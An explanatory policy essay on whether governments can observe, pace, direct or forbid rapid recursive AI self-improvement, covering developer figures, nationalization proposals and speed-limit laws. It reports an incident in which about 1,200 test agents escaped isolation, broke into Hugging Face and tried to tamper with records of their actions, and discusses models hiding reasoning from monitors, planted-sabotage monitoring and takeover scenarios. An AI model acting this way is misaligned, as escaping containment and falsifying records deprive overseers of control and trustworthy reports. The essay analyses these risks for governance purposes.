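# Whether Rapid Recursive AI Self-Improvement Can Be Governed by the State

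## What recursive self-improvement is and what state control could mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better still. If the loop runs fast enough, years of progress could take months or less, an outcome researchers call an intelligence explosion. For decades RSI was a thought experiment. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier developers, published figures on their progress towards RSI, and some of the people in charge of the work asked for restraint. When OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Only a state can make such rules mandatory,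 and people who know the technology well disagree about whether any state could do so effectively and whether it should try.

### Good's argument

The reasoning behind RSI goes back to 1965 and I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human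 survival depends on building one early.

The repetition is only implicit in Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes it explicitly. A first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. The argument leaves open how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, and whether the gains continue or quickly fizzle out. It also assumes that everyone knows what "better" means. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, pointed out in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that refining the definition of "better" might be part of each new system's job. Systems a few generations later could then differ considerably from the first. Zittrain also took this as a sign of how hard it is to start such a process.

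Good's account starts with a machine already superior to people at everything. The loop that companies run today began well before that point, with systems that still do some parts of the job worse than a competent researcher. A government that waited for an ultraintelligent machine before acting would find the process well under way.

### Once round the loop

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the loop as it runs inside the company. Anthropic produced the figures itself and sells the product they describe, but they show how the parts of the loop fit together.

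A person sets a goal, and an AI agent (a model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself) writes the code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. An automated reviewer, also Claude, checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws.

To test models on experiments, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speedups because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

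Deciding which experiments are worth running has proved harder to hand over to AI. In one project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best achievable scores. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another test, which used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, the best Claude model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

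The company uses the results of the experiments to train a new model, and a large training run can take three months or more. It then uses the finished model internally, often before anyone outside knows that the model exists. The new model takes over the coding and the experiments from its predecessor, completing one cycle of the loop.

Anthropic has already found that human code review slows development, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. This gives a company racing against rivals a lasting incentive to reduce human involvement, even though the people in the loop are a safeguard.

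### Software and hardware

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between hardware and software improvements that AI systems can make to their successors. Its co-authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hardware improvements raise the quality or quantity of compute, the hardware used to train and run AI. Software improvements are changes to data, algorithms, code and working methods, such as better artificial training data or a training procedure that needs fewer calculations.

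The routes differ most in speed. A developer can use improved software in its research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven explosion may not need new hardware either. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the compute that a single frontier developer already has could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. Diminishing returns and the time that experiments take might still slow progress, but there is little evidence on either.

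The hardware route is easier for a government to observe than the software route. A chip factory or data centre has a known location and takes years to build, while a better algorithm can move from one employee's experiment into the next training run without any sign visible to outsiders. But software research also uses compute, both to test ideas and to run the AI systems that generate them, so data centres give governments a physical point of control over the software route too.

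### Weak and strong recursion

Much of the public argument about RSI confuses AI that helps build better AI with AI that does so on its own. Ord uses the term for everything from AI giving slight help to AI doing all the work. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, proposed clearer terms in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Ball thinks no technology has ever done this.

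Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI companies and almost no evidence of strong recursion. The best outside evidence so far supports that reading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role.

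The line between the two kinds is less sharp than their names suggest. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. At some point as this share grows, the supervision becomes nominal, but no one has said where. Weak recursion is also not necessarily slow or safe. Ball, who opposes banning it, accepts that it could increase capabilities faster than ever before and make the leading systems considerably more dangerous.

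By December 2026 the leading companies had automated most of their coding and a growing part of their research, while people still directed the work. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that the company might be about to meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, and had set March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher. Private firms decide what to train and how much of the work to hand over to AI, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to regulate their own safety, according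 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Four degrees of state control

State control of RSI can mean any power a government holds over this process. The four degrees of control are observing the process, limiting its pace, directing it and forbidding it.

A reporting duty is one way for the state to observe AI research. Developers would have to give the government specified figures at regular intervals, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, two of the indicators that Chan and colleagues propose. At present, companies decide what outsiders see. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact anything in the report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the company removed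 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show others how to go faster. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid some of that difficulty, though the company would have to trust the regulator with its secrets.

A government could limit the pace by capping how much capability may rise in a month or a year. Ord lists such speed limits among the possible restrictions, along with enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. A regulator would have to choose a measure of capability and test each new system against it. A developer that had used up its allowance would wait before training or deploying the next one. The measure is the weak point because, without an exact definition of "better", a developer can stay under the cap on the official test while improving rapidly in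 ways the test leaves out.

Directing the process means choosing what it works on. A government can, for example, pay for computing time and reserve it for research into alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) or into treatments for neglected diseases. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes and tax incentives for the same ends. In the strongest form of direction, the state owns or commands the most advanced AI development.

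Forbidding recursive self-improvement would require a legal ban, which could be narrow or broad. A narrow ban might make it an offence to let an AI system design and train its successor without meaningful human control. A broad one might cover nearly all use of AI in AI research, including most of the leading companies' current work. Even a temporary ban would need detailed terms. Anthropic, discussing a pause, observes that a credible one has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

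A government does not have to take these in order. It could forbid one practice and leave everything else alone, or offer prizes without inspecting anyone. But if it could not observe companies, a speed limit or a ban would restrain only those that chose to obey.

A state could try to control whether recursive self-improvement starts, how fast it runs, or how people use the results. Weak recursion has already started, so a state can no longer decide whether it begins, but that decision may still be open for strong recursion. Speed depends on decisions inside a few companies and on the compute they can get. Use is spread across the whole economy, where governments already have many ways to intervene. Faster research does not by itself speed up drug trials, and Anthropic concedes that such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people. Some of these bottlenecks are laws, so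 a state could lose all influence over the speed of AI research and still have considerable influence over what reaches hospitals or power grids, at least as long as the systems themselves remain under human control.

### Could it, and should it?

Whether a state could control RSI is a factual question about technology and institutions, separate from whether it should. Officials would have to detect what is going on, understand it in time, be able to interrupt it, and cope with developers in other countries. Whether they should try depends on what people stand to gain and lose. An intelligence explosion might bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and delay would harm the people who need them. But the explosion might also lead to the loss of human control over AI. A government with the power to prevent that could abuse it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that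 lets officials slow down every company except a favoured one.

Whether state control is feasible and whether it is desirable are separate questions, so someone may think it entirely feasible and still a terrible idea. But feasibility affects desirability, because control that works only in part can be worse than none. Anthropic holds that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Control also depends on whether people are willing to exercise it. Zittrain suspects that there may be ways to reverse course even after systems begin to improve themselves, but that people may be collectively unwilling to use them because of what cheap superintelligence would offer.

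There are four positions on these two questions. Supporters of a government-led project think a public authority should own or command a technology this powerful. Those who favour private development under public limits would let companies build the technology while the state inspects them, sets conditions and, where necessary, slows them down. Opponents of state direction expect governments to direct it badly or abuse their power, and would rely on competition, ordinary law and society's gradual adaptation. Prohibitionists think nobody, public or private, can yet run recursive self-improvement safely, so they want states to forbid it.

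## The case for a government-led project

Supporters of a government-led project think that AI systems able to speed up their own development are too dangerous, and too easy to steal, for private companies to control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all intellectual work and arrive shortly before superintelligence. In the section "IV. The Project", he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

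Aschenbrenner called this mainly a forecast, but he also argued that no other arrangement could work. His model was the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he did not think the government would need to seize the companies outright. AI companies and cloud providers would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that functioned as a national defence project, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would keep the military uses for itself. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian versions, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

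### Aschenbrenner's premises

The first argument for a government-led project is that it could better protect AI models from theft. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese intelligence to make stealing them its top priority, and he doubted that any company could prevent this alone. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the threat in detail, including the risks from hardware supply chains, energy systems and personnel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Recursive self-improvement makes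 theft more dangerous, because whoever steals a model that can do AI research can start the same self-improvement loop elsewhere.

Aschenbrenner thought security was almost reason enough for a government project, but the threat of theft supports government help with security more clearly than it supports government command. Officials already vet staff at private defence contractors, and they could do the same at an AI company while its managers kept deciding what to build.

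Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command does require the state to be in charge. He reasoned that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon, and that democracies put such weapons under elected governments. A chief executive whose AI systems had replaced most of the staff could attempt a coup without any employee's cooperation. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed when first tested. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and took him back within days. Aschenbrenner also suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

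The weak point of this case is that automation would also erode the restraints on government. Officers can refuse an illegal order, but a president would need fewer of them if AI systems could carry out orders instead.

Aschenbrenner argued for central decisions on safety because they would have to be made quickly. He imagined a year in which the situation changes every week. Some tests of the latest system look ambiguous, and a three-month delay would give more confidence that the next one is safe, but an intelligence report indicates that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A regulator that spends years writing standards cannot decide in time whether to wait. Competing companies cannot make that decision well either, because whichever one waits loses ground. A single project could use part of its lead to wait. Aschenbrenner admitted that he was not confident a government would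 be competent at this, and claimed only that leaving it to startups would be worse.

Merging the American projects helps because it replaces several decision-makers with one, who would no longer fear a domestic rival but would still fear a Chinese one.

To deal with foreign rivals, Aschenbrenner proposed two agreements. Under the closer agreement, democracies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. The looser agreement would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Only states can make such agreements, so governments would have to be involved, but they would not have to own the laboratories,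 just as they need not own the chemical industry to sign a treaty on chemical weapons. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay critical of his national-security framing, argues that he was too pessimistic about international collaboration and did not adequately consider a pause.

### The forecast and events up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have held up well. He expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and the leading companies had automated most of their own coding by late 2026.

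The politics have gone differently from Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, officials to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. By December 2026 the leading companies had not merged. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was considering it, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September President Trump rejected calls from the heads of both companies to slow development, citing competition with China. He shared Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes but did not adopt the project. Later that month the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. Aschenbrenner had thought they might merge voluntarily too, but this agreement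 left each under its own management.

The government also did not lock down the technology as Aschenbrenner expected. A January 2026 rule let companies sell some AI chips to China, case by case, in return for a share of the proceeds, as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* explains. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, counts commercial deals and looser export controls as departures from the security response he predicted. It rates his forecasts on computing and energy above those on political coalitions.

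Aschenbrenner's window for a government project runs until the end of 2028, and at least one person he expected to lose control to the state has some sympathy for the idea. According to Futurism, Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though that did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. A late start would weaken the case, because Aschenbrenner wanted a couple of years to carry out the security programme and build a working merged laboratory. He warned that if the government stepped in only at the end, the secrets and weights would already have been stolen.

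### Manhattan or Apollo

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to race to and acquire AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the Apollo programme would be a better model than the Manhattan Project. By their estimate, each programme cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They think AGI will be valuable in countless fields, so the country that applies it most widely will gain most. They would fund AI education,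 research into alternatives to today's models, safety and security work, shared data and a large expansion of energy supply.

They also argue that secrecy would reduce public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but fears about radiation and its association with weapons dramatically slowed its adoption. A militarized project might provoke a similar reaction to AI. Such a project might also push China into a contest over power plants and data centres, which China builds faster than the United States.

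This is a good answer to the Commission's belief that reaching AGI first is decisive, but it is less convincing on theft. Chessen and Martell say that attempts to restrict AGI knowledge will probably fail because the underlying methods have spread worldwide since 2017. But a particular model's weights can stay secret even if the general methods are widely known, and Chessen and Martell themselves want protection for models that may cost $100 billion to train. Their programme would support the companies with public funding and infrastructure without taking command of them, so Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives would remain.

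### What a safer project would need

Aschenbrenner left open how a project would work, and wrote that almost no one had tried to work this out. Hastings-Woodhouse later tried, using expert interviews and taking no position on whether centralization is wise. The report announces four priorities for the project but gives only three: keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon the rush to AGI if it proves unsafe, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists. It then describes seven safety features, each aimed at a different way such a project could go wrong.

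| Safety feature | What it involves | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, extra reports when compute rises or dangerous abilities appear, and protected channels for dissent | Leaders hear of a danger too late, or staff keep quiet for fear of retaliation |
| Pause protocols | Power for any technical employee to halt a training run, with senior approval for longer halts | Development carries on past a dangerous threshold |
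| Board oversight | A civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress | Officials who want to win the race approve an unsafe system |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to test the safety work and another to estimate the probability of catastrophe | Safeguards look effective but fail, or managers shade their risk estimates |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals, and plans for theft, threats of war and an attempted internal coup | An imagined race encourages recklessness, or a crisis escalates |
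| Verification project | Tools for checking compliance with international limits, such as controls built into chips | A deal to slow down fails because neither side can check on the other |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI researchers may do and on how much they may speed up the work | AI research outruns human oversight |

The technical team would have to present a safety case to the board at several points: before a large training run, after its main stage, before internal deployment and whenever a model is to receive wider access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The nuclear industry already works to such a standard. Reactor designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

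The automated research plan is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if automated researchers made development 30 times faster, keeping up with them could take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. The project should therefore put a hard limit on the speed-up. A single project has an advantage over competing companies because it can set one threshold for stopping without fear that a less careful domestic rival will overtake it.

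Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025. Following the rules would therefore delay AGI until the science improves, which is a problem for anyone who wants a project in order to win a race. A government that set up a project to beat China would be under pressure to weaken the features that made the project safer than the companies, and it could do so in secret.

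### Would the government need to take over the industry?

Sceptics of a single project doubt that the government could consolidate the industry. Private investors have put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI, and the industry's tens of thousands of workers and close ties to the wider economy make it very different from nuclear research in the 1940s. OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in late 2026, and Google's AI work is closely integrated with the rest of its business. A forced merger would bring years of litigation and remove the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead.

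A joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner proposed would avoid some of these obstacles, and the government has legal means to press companies to join. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, allows the government to compel companies to accept contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use these powers to take up so much compute that no one outside the project could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Aschenbrenner's broader answer was that governments move quickly when frightened. In the spring of 2020, Congress went from near inaction on Covid-19 to spending more than a tenth of national output within weeks.

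Other analysts expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control step by step without taking ownership. The government might begin with reporting duties and resident inspectors, then require approval for large training runs, and later appoint directors or executives. Each step would address a particular security worry with fewer drawbacks than a takeover. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalization in this sense has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes. Events in 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's.

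The two forecasts are closer than they look, since enough of these steps together would produce something like his joint venture. But many separate powers over several companies do not create a single chain of command. If a dangerous result appeared, an inspector, a licensing office and a government-appointed director might each assume that another would order a halt. Soft nationalization suits a process that takes years, so anyone who expects the decisive period to last months has more reason to want a single project in place beforehand.

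Governments also keep military secrets without running the industries that supply their armed forces. Private firms make steel, electricity and jet engines, and the state guards the last stages of production, such as the assembly of a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. AI may resemble electricity, a general input that becomes a weapon only when combined with secret plans and data. If so, the armed forces can buy it from private suppliers and protect the plans and data themselves.

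The comparison works for many military uses but less well for AI research. A thief could use a stolen model to design its successor without any Pentagon secrets, because the dangerous ability is in the weights. Even so, this is a reason to guard a few companies' models and research methods very closely, and doing that would still leave chip factories, data centres and most of the staff in private hands.

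### Public ownership as a question of wealth and accountability

Other advocates of public ownership focus on who profits from AI and who answers to the public for it, so their argument does not depend on the threat of foreign espionage. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to pay a one-time tax in shares equal to half their equity. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay a 5% dividend each year, enough for more than $1,000 per American. The dividend is also supposed to support health care, education and housing, according to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. But 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying every American $1,000 would use up nearly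 all of it.

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes him as also wanting Americans to have "the ability to slow it down". Under his bill, Newsday reported, seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would use a public fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, they could block a shareholder resolution or a slate of directors, but could not pass a resolution or elect a slate alone. Shareholders do not normally vote on training runs, so the commissioners' influence over the pace of research would be indirect and slow. TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing.

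The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further and calls for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He points out that AI researchers themselves talk about catastrophe, and that one senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block a model's release only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he would not trust their owners in either case. When readers took him to be proposing a bailout, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He calls nationalization a question of sovereignty and proposes using the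 Defense Production Act to carry it out.

The powers that Hastings-Woodhouse describes cover contracts and supplies, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Ackerman's plan to achieve public accountability without payment would therefore probably fail, though these obstacles needn't defeat his case for that goal.

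The Trump administration has considered much smaller stakes. Dolan's *Automatic for the people* recounts that senior officials held preliminary talks with AI companies in June 2026 about giving up shares voluntarily, and that Trump said such a deal could become almost "a partnership with the American public". OpenAI discussed a stake of 5% and suggested that other leading companies contribute as much. Anthropic had held no such talks by July, according to a Reuters source cited by CoinGape. Trump later said that he "might" take stakes in both companies, and in November he was open to taking a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. By December the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

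Stakes like these can work against government control. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compared the government to a referee who owns part of the teams. By Dolan's account, the government's 10% stake in Intel rose from about $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. A government hoping for similar gains from an AI company would have a reason to let it move quickly. Kalash proposes putting any stake in a separate public fund with limited or suspended voting rights, no power over model outputs and no role in regulation. Such a fund would spread the profits without giving the government any say in how quickly companies automate their research.

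## The case for private development under public limits

Supporters of private development under public limits would let companies keep building AI, while the state set the conditions for building the next system. They point to nuclear power and banking. Chan and colleagues cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at reactors, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Commission owns no reactors but can order one to shut down.

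This arrangement also separates the developer from the body that judges whether its work is safe. A government that ran the only project would have to judge the safety of its own work, with its prestige and military plans depending on the answer. A regulator has less to lose by ordering a halt, and a company that thinks the order unlawful can challenge it in court.

### A programme for the state

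Chan and colleagues want governments to gain visibility into automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain it, and prepare society to adapt. Visibility means reporting and inspection, and the other two goals depend on it.

A government could constrain the process by making further development conditional on safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of AI systems that do research. It could work out procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research workloads. It could also require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection.

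An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why isolation matters. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Adaptation is necessary because some defences will stay slow however fast AI becomes. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to fund medical countermeasures and write emergency plans in advance. They also want safeguards on governments' own use of AI, such as requiring their AI systems to follow the law.

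Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these powers in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. But they mostly ask policymakers to "consider" the measures, and they do not specify the thresholds.

### Why company leaders asked for limits

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

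Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and researchers could not have studied problems that did not yet exist. Today's models have those problems, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic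 CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar case in *An Alien Mind* (2026), six days before Amodei. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole. He would turn the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into mandatory "safety bars" for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

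Pachocki is concerned partly because one of OpenAI's main safety checks is becoming less reliable. The company reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend against other AI. He accepts this need but says it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

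Competition weakens voluntary limits. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that a company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors could use that exception. A legal limit would bind its domestic competitors as well.

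### How pacing would work

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A law would have to specify what triggers the limit, what it restricts, what lifts it and who decides.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would set a speed limit to prevent full RSI, or strong recursion. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that produced a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

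He also wants the agency to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute, which would be easier to check but would miss gains from better software.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

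| Limit | Trigger | What it restricts | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | A new frontier model | Use of the model to improve later ones | The passing of 14 days | Anthropic |
| Proposed legal wait | A much more capable model | Use of the model in frontier development, except for safety work | The passing of 60 to 90 days, or longer if extended | A qualified agency |
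| Proposed capability threshold | A model above the threshold without equivalent safety gains | Training or deployment | Equivalent safety gains | A qualified agency |
| Pachocki's safety bars | A plan to continue development | Further development | Meeting the bar | Auditors, agencies or international bodies |

If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26, however fast the AI systems work. A large training run can already take three months, so a 14-day wait would add about a sixth to each cycle, and a 90-day wait could double it. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the older model could keep working on the successor during the wait. A wait also does not limit how much better each generation may be, so Amodei needs the capability threshold as well.

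### A hypothetical case

Suppose a law imposes a 90-day wait on any model that can complete a month-long research project by itself. The agency also requires the developer's monitoring to catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts that testers plant in the research code. These figures are invented to illustrate how the rules would work together.

A company finishes training such a model at the beginning of March and notifies the agency, which starts the clock. The company keeps selling its previous model and using it for research. The new model may look for security flaws and help improve the monitoring, but it may not write training code for its successor. Evaluators inside the company check the logs to make sure it doesn't.

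In the seventh week, the testers plant 200 sabotage attempts, and the monitoring catches 160, or 80%. The agency tells the company that the limit will stay in place after the 90 days unless the result improves. Engineers find that the monitoring skips one kind of code change, and they fix the gap. In the seventeenth week, the monitoring catches 192 of 200, or 96%, and the agency lifts the limit at the end of June.

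A rival reaches the same level of capability at the start of April. Its monitoring passes the first test, so it waits only the 90 days and can also use its model by about the end of June. The first company has lost a month's lead because it neglected its monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to fix such problems before training ends next time.

The company could also try to get round the law by dividing one large advance into several small updates, each too modest to trigger the wait. Chan and colleagues note that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, so the agency would have to measure the total gain since the last version it approved. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI, citing the training of models on human feedback, which was key to the first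 AI assistants. A company could honestly describe some research as safety work and still end up with a more capable model.

### The Frontier Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A new under secretary would license independent organizations to assess developers' practices.

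This is an emergency brake, whereas pacing would apply to every large advance. To use it, an official would have to show that the danger was close, with evidence that might exist only inside the company. If monitoring caught only 80% of planted sabotage, that would be a good reason to extend a routine wait, but it would probably not prove that catastrophe was imminent. The state could have both powers and reserve the emergency brake for dangers that the routine checks missed.

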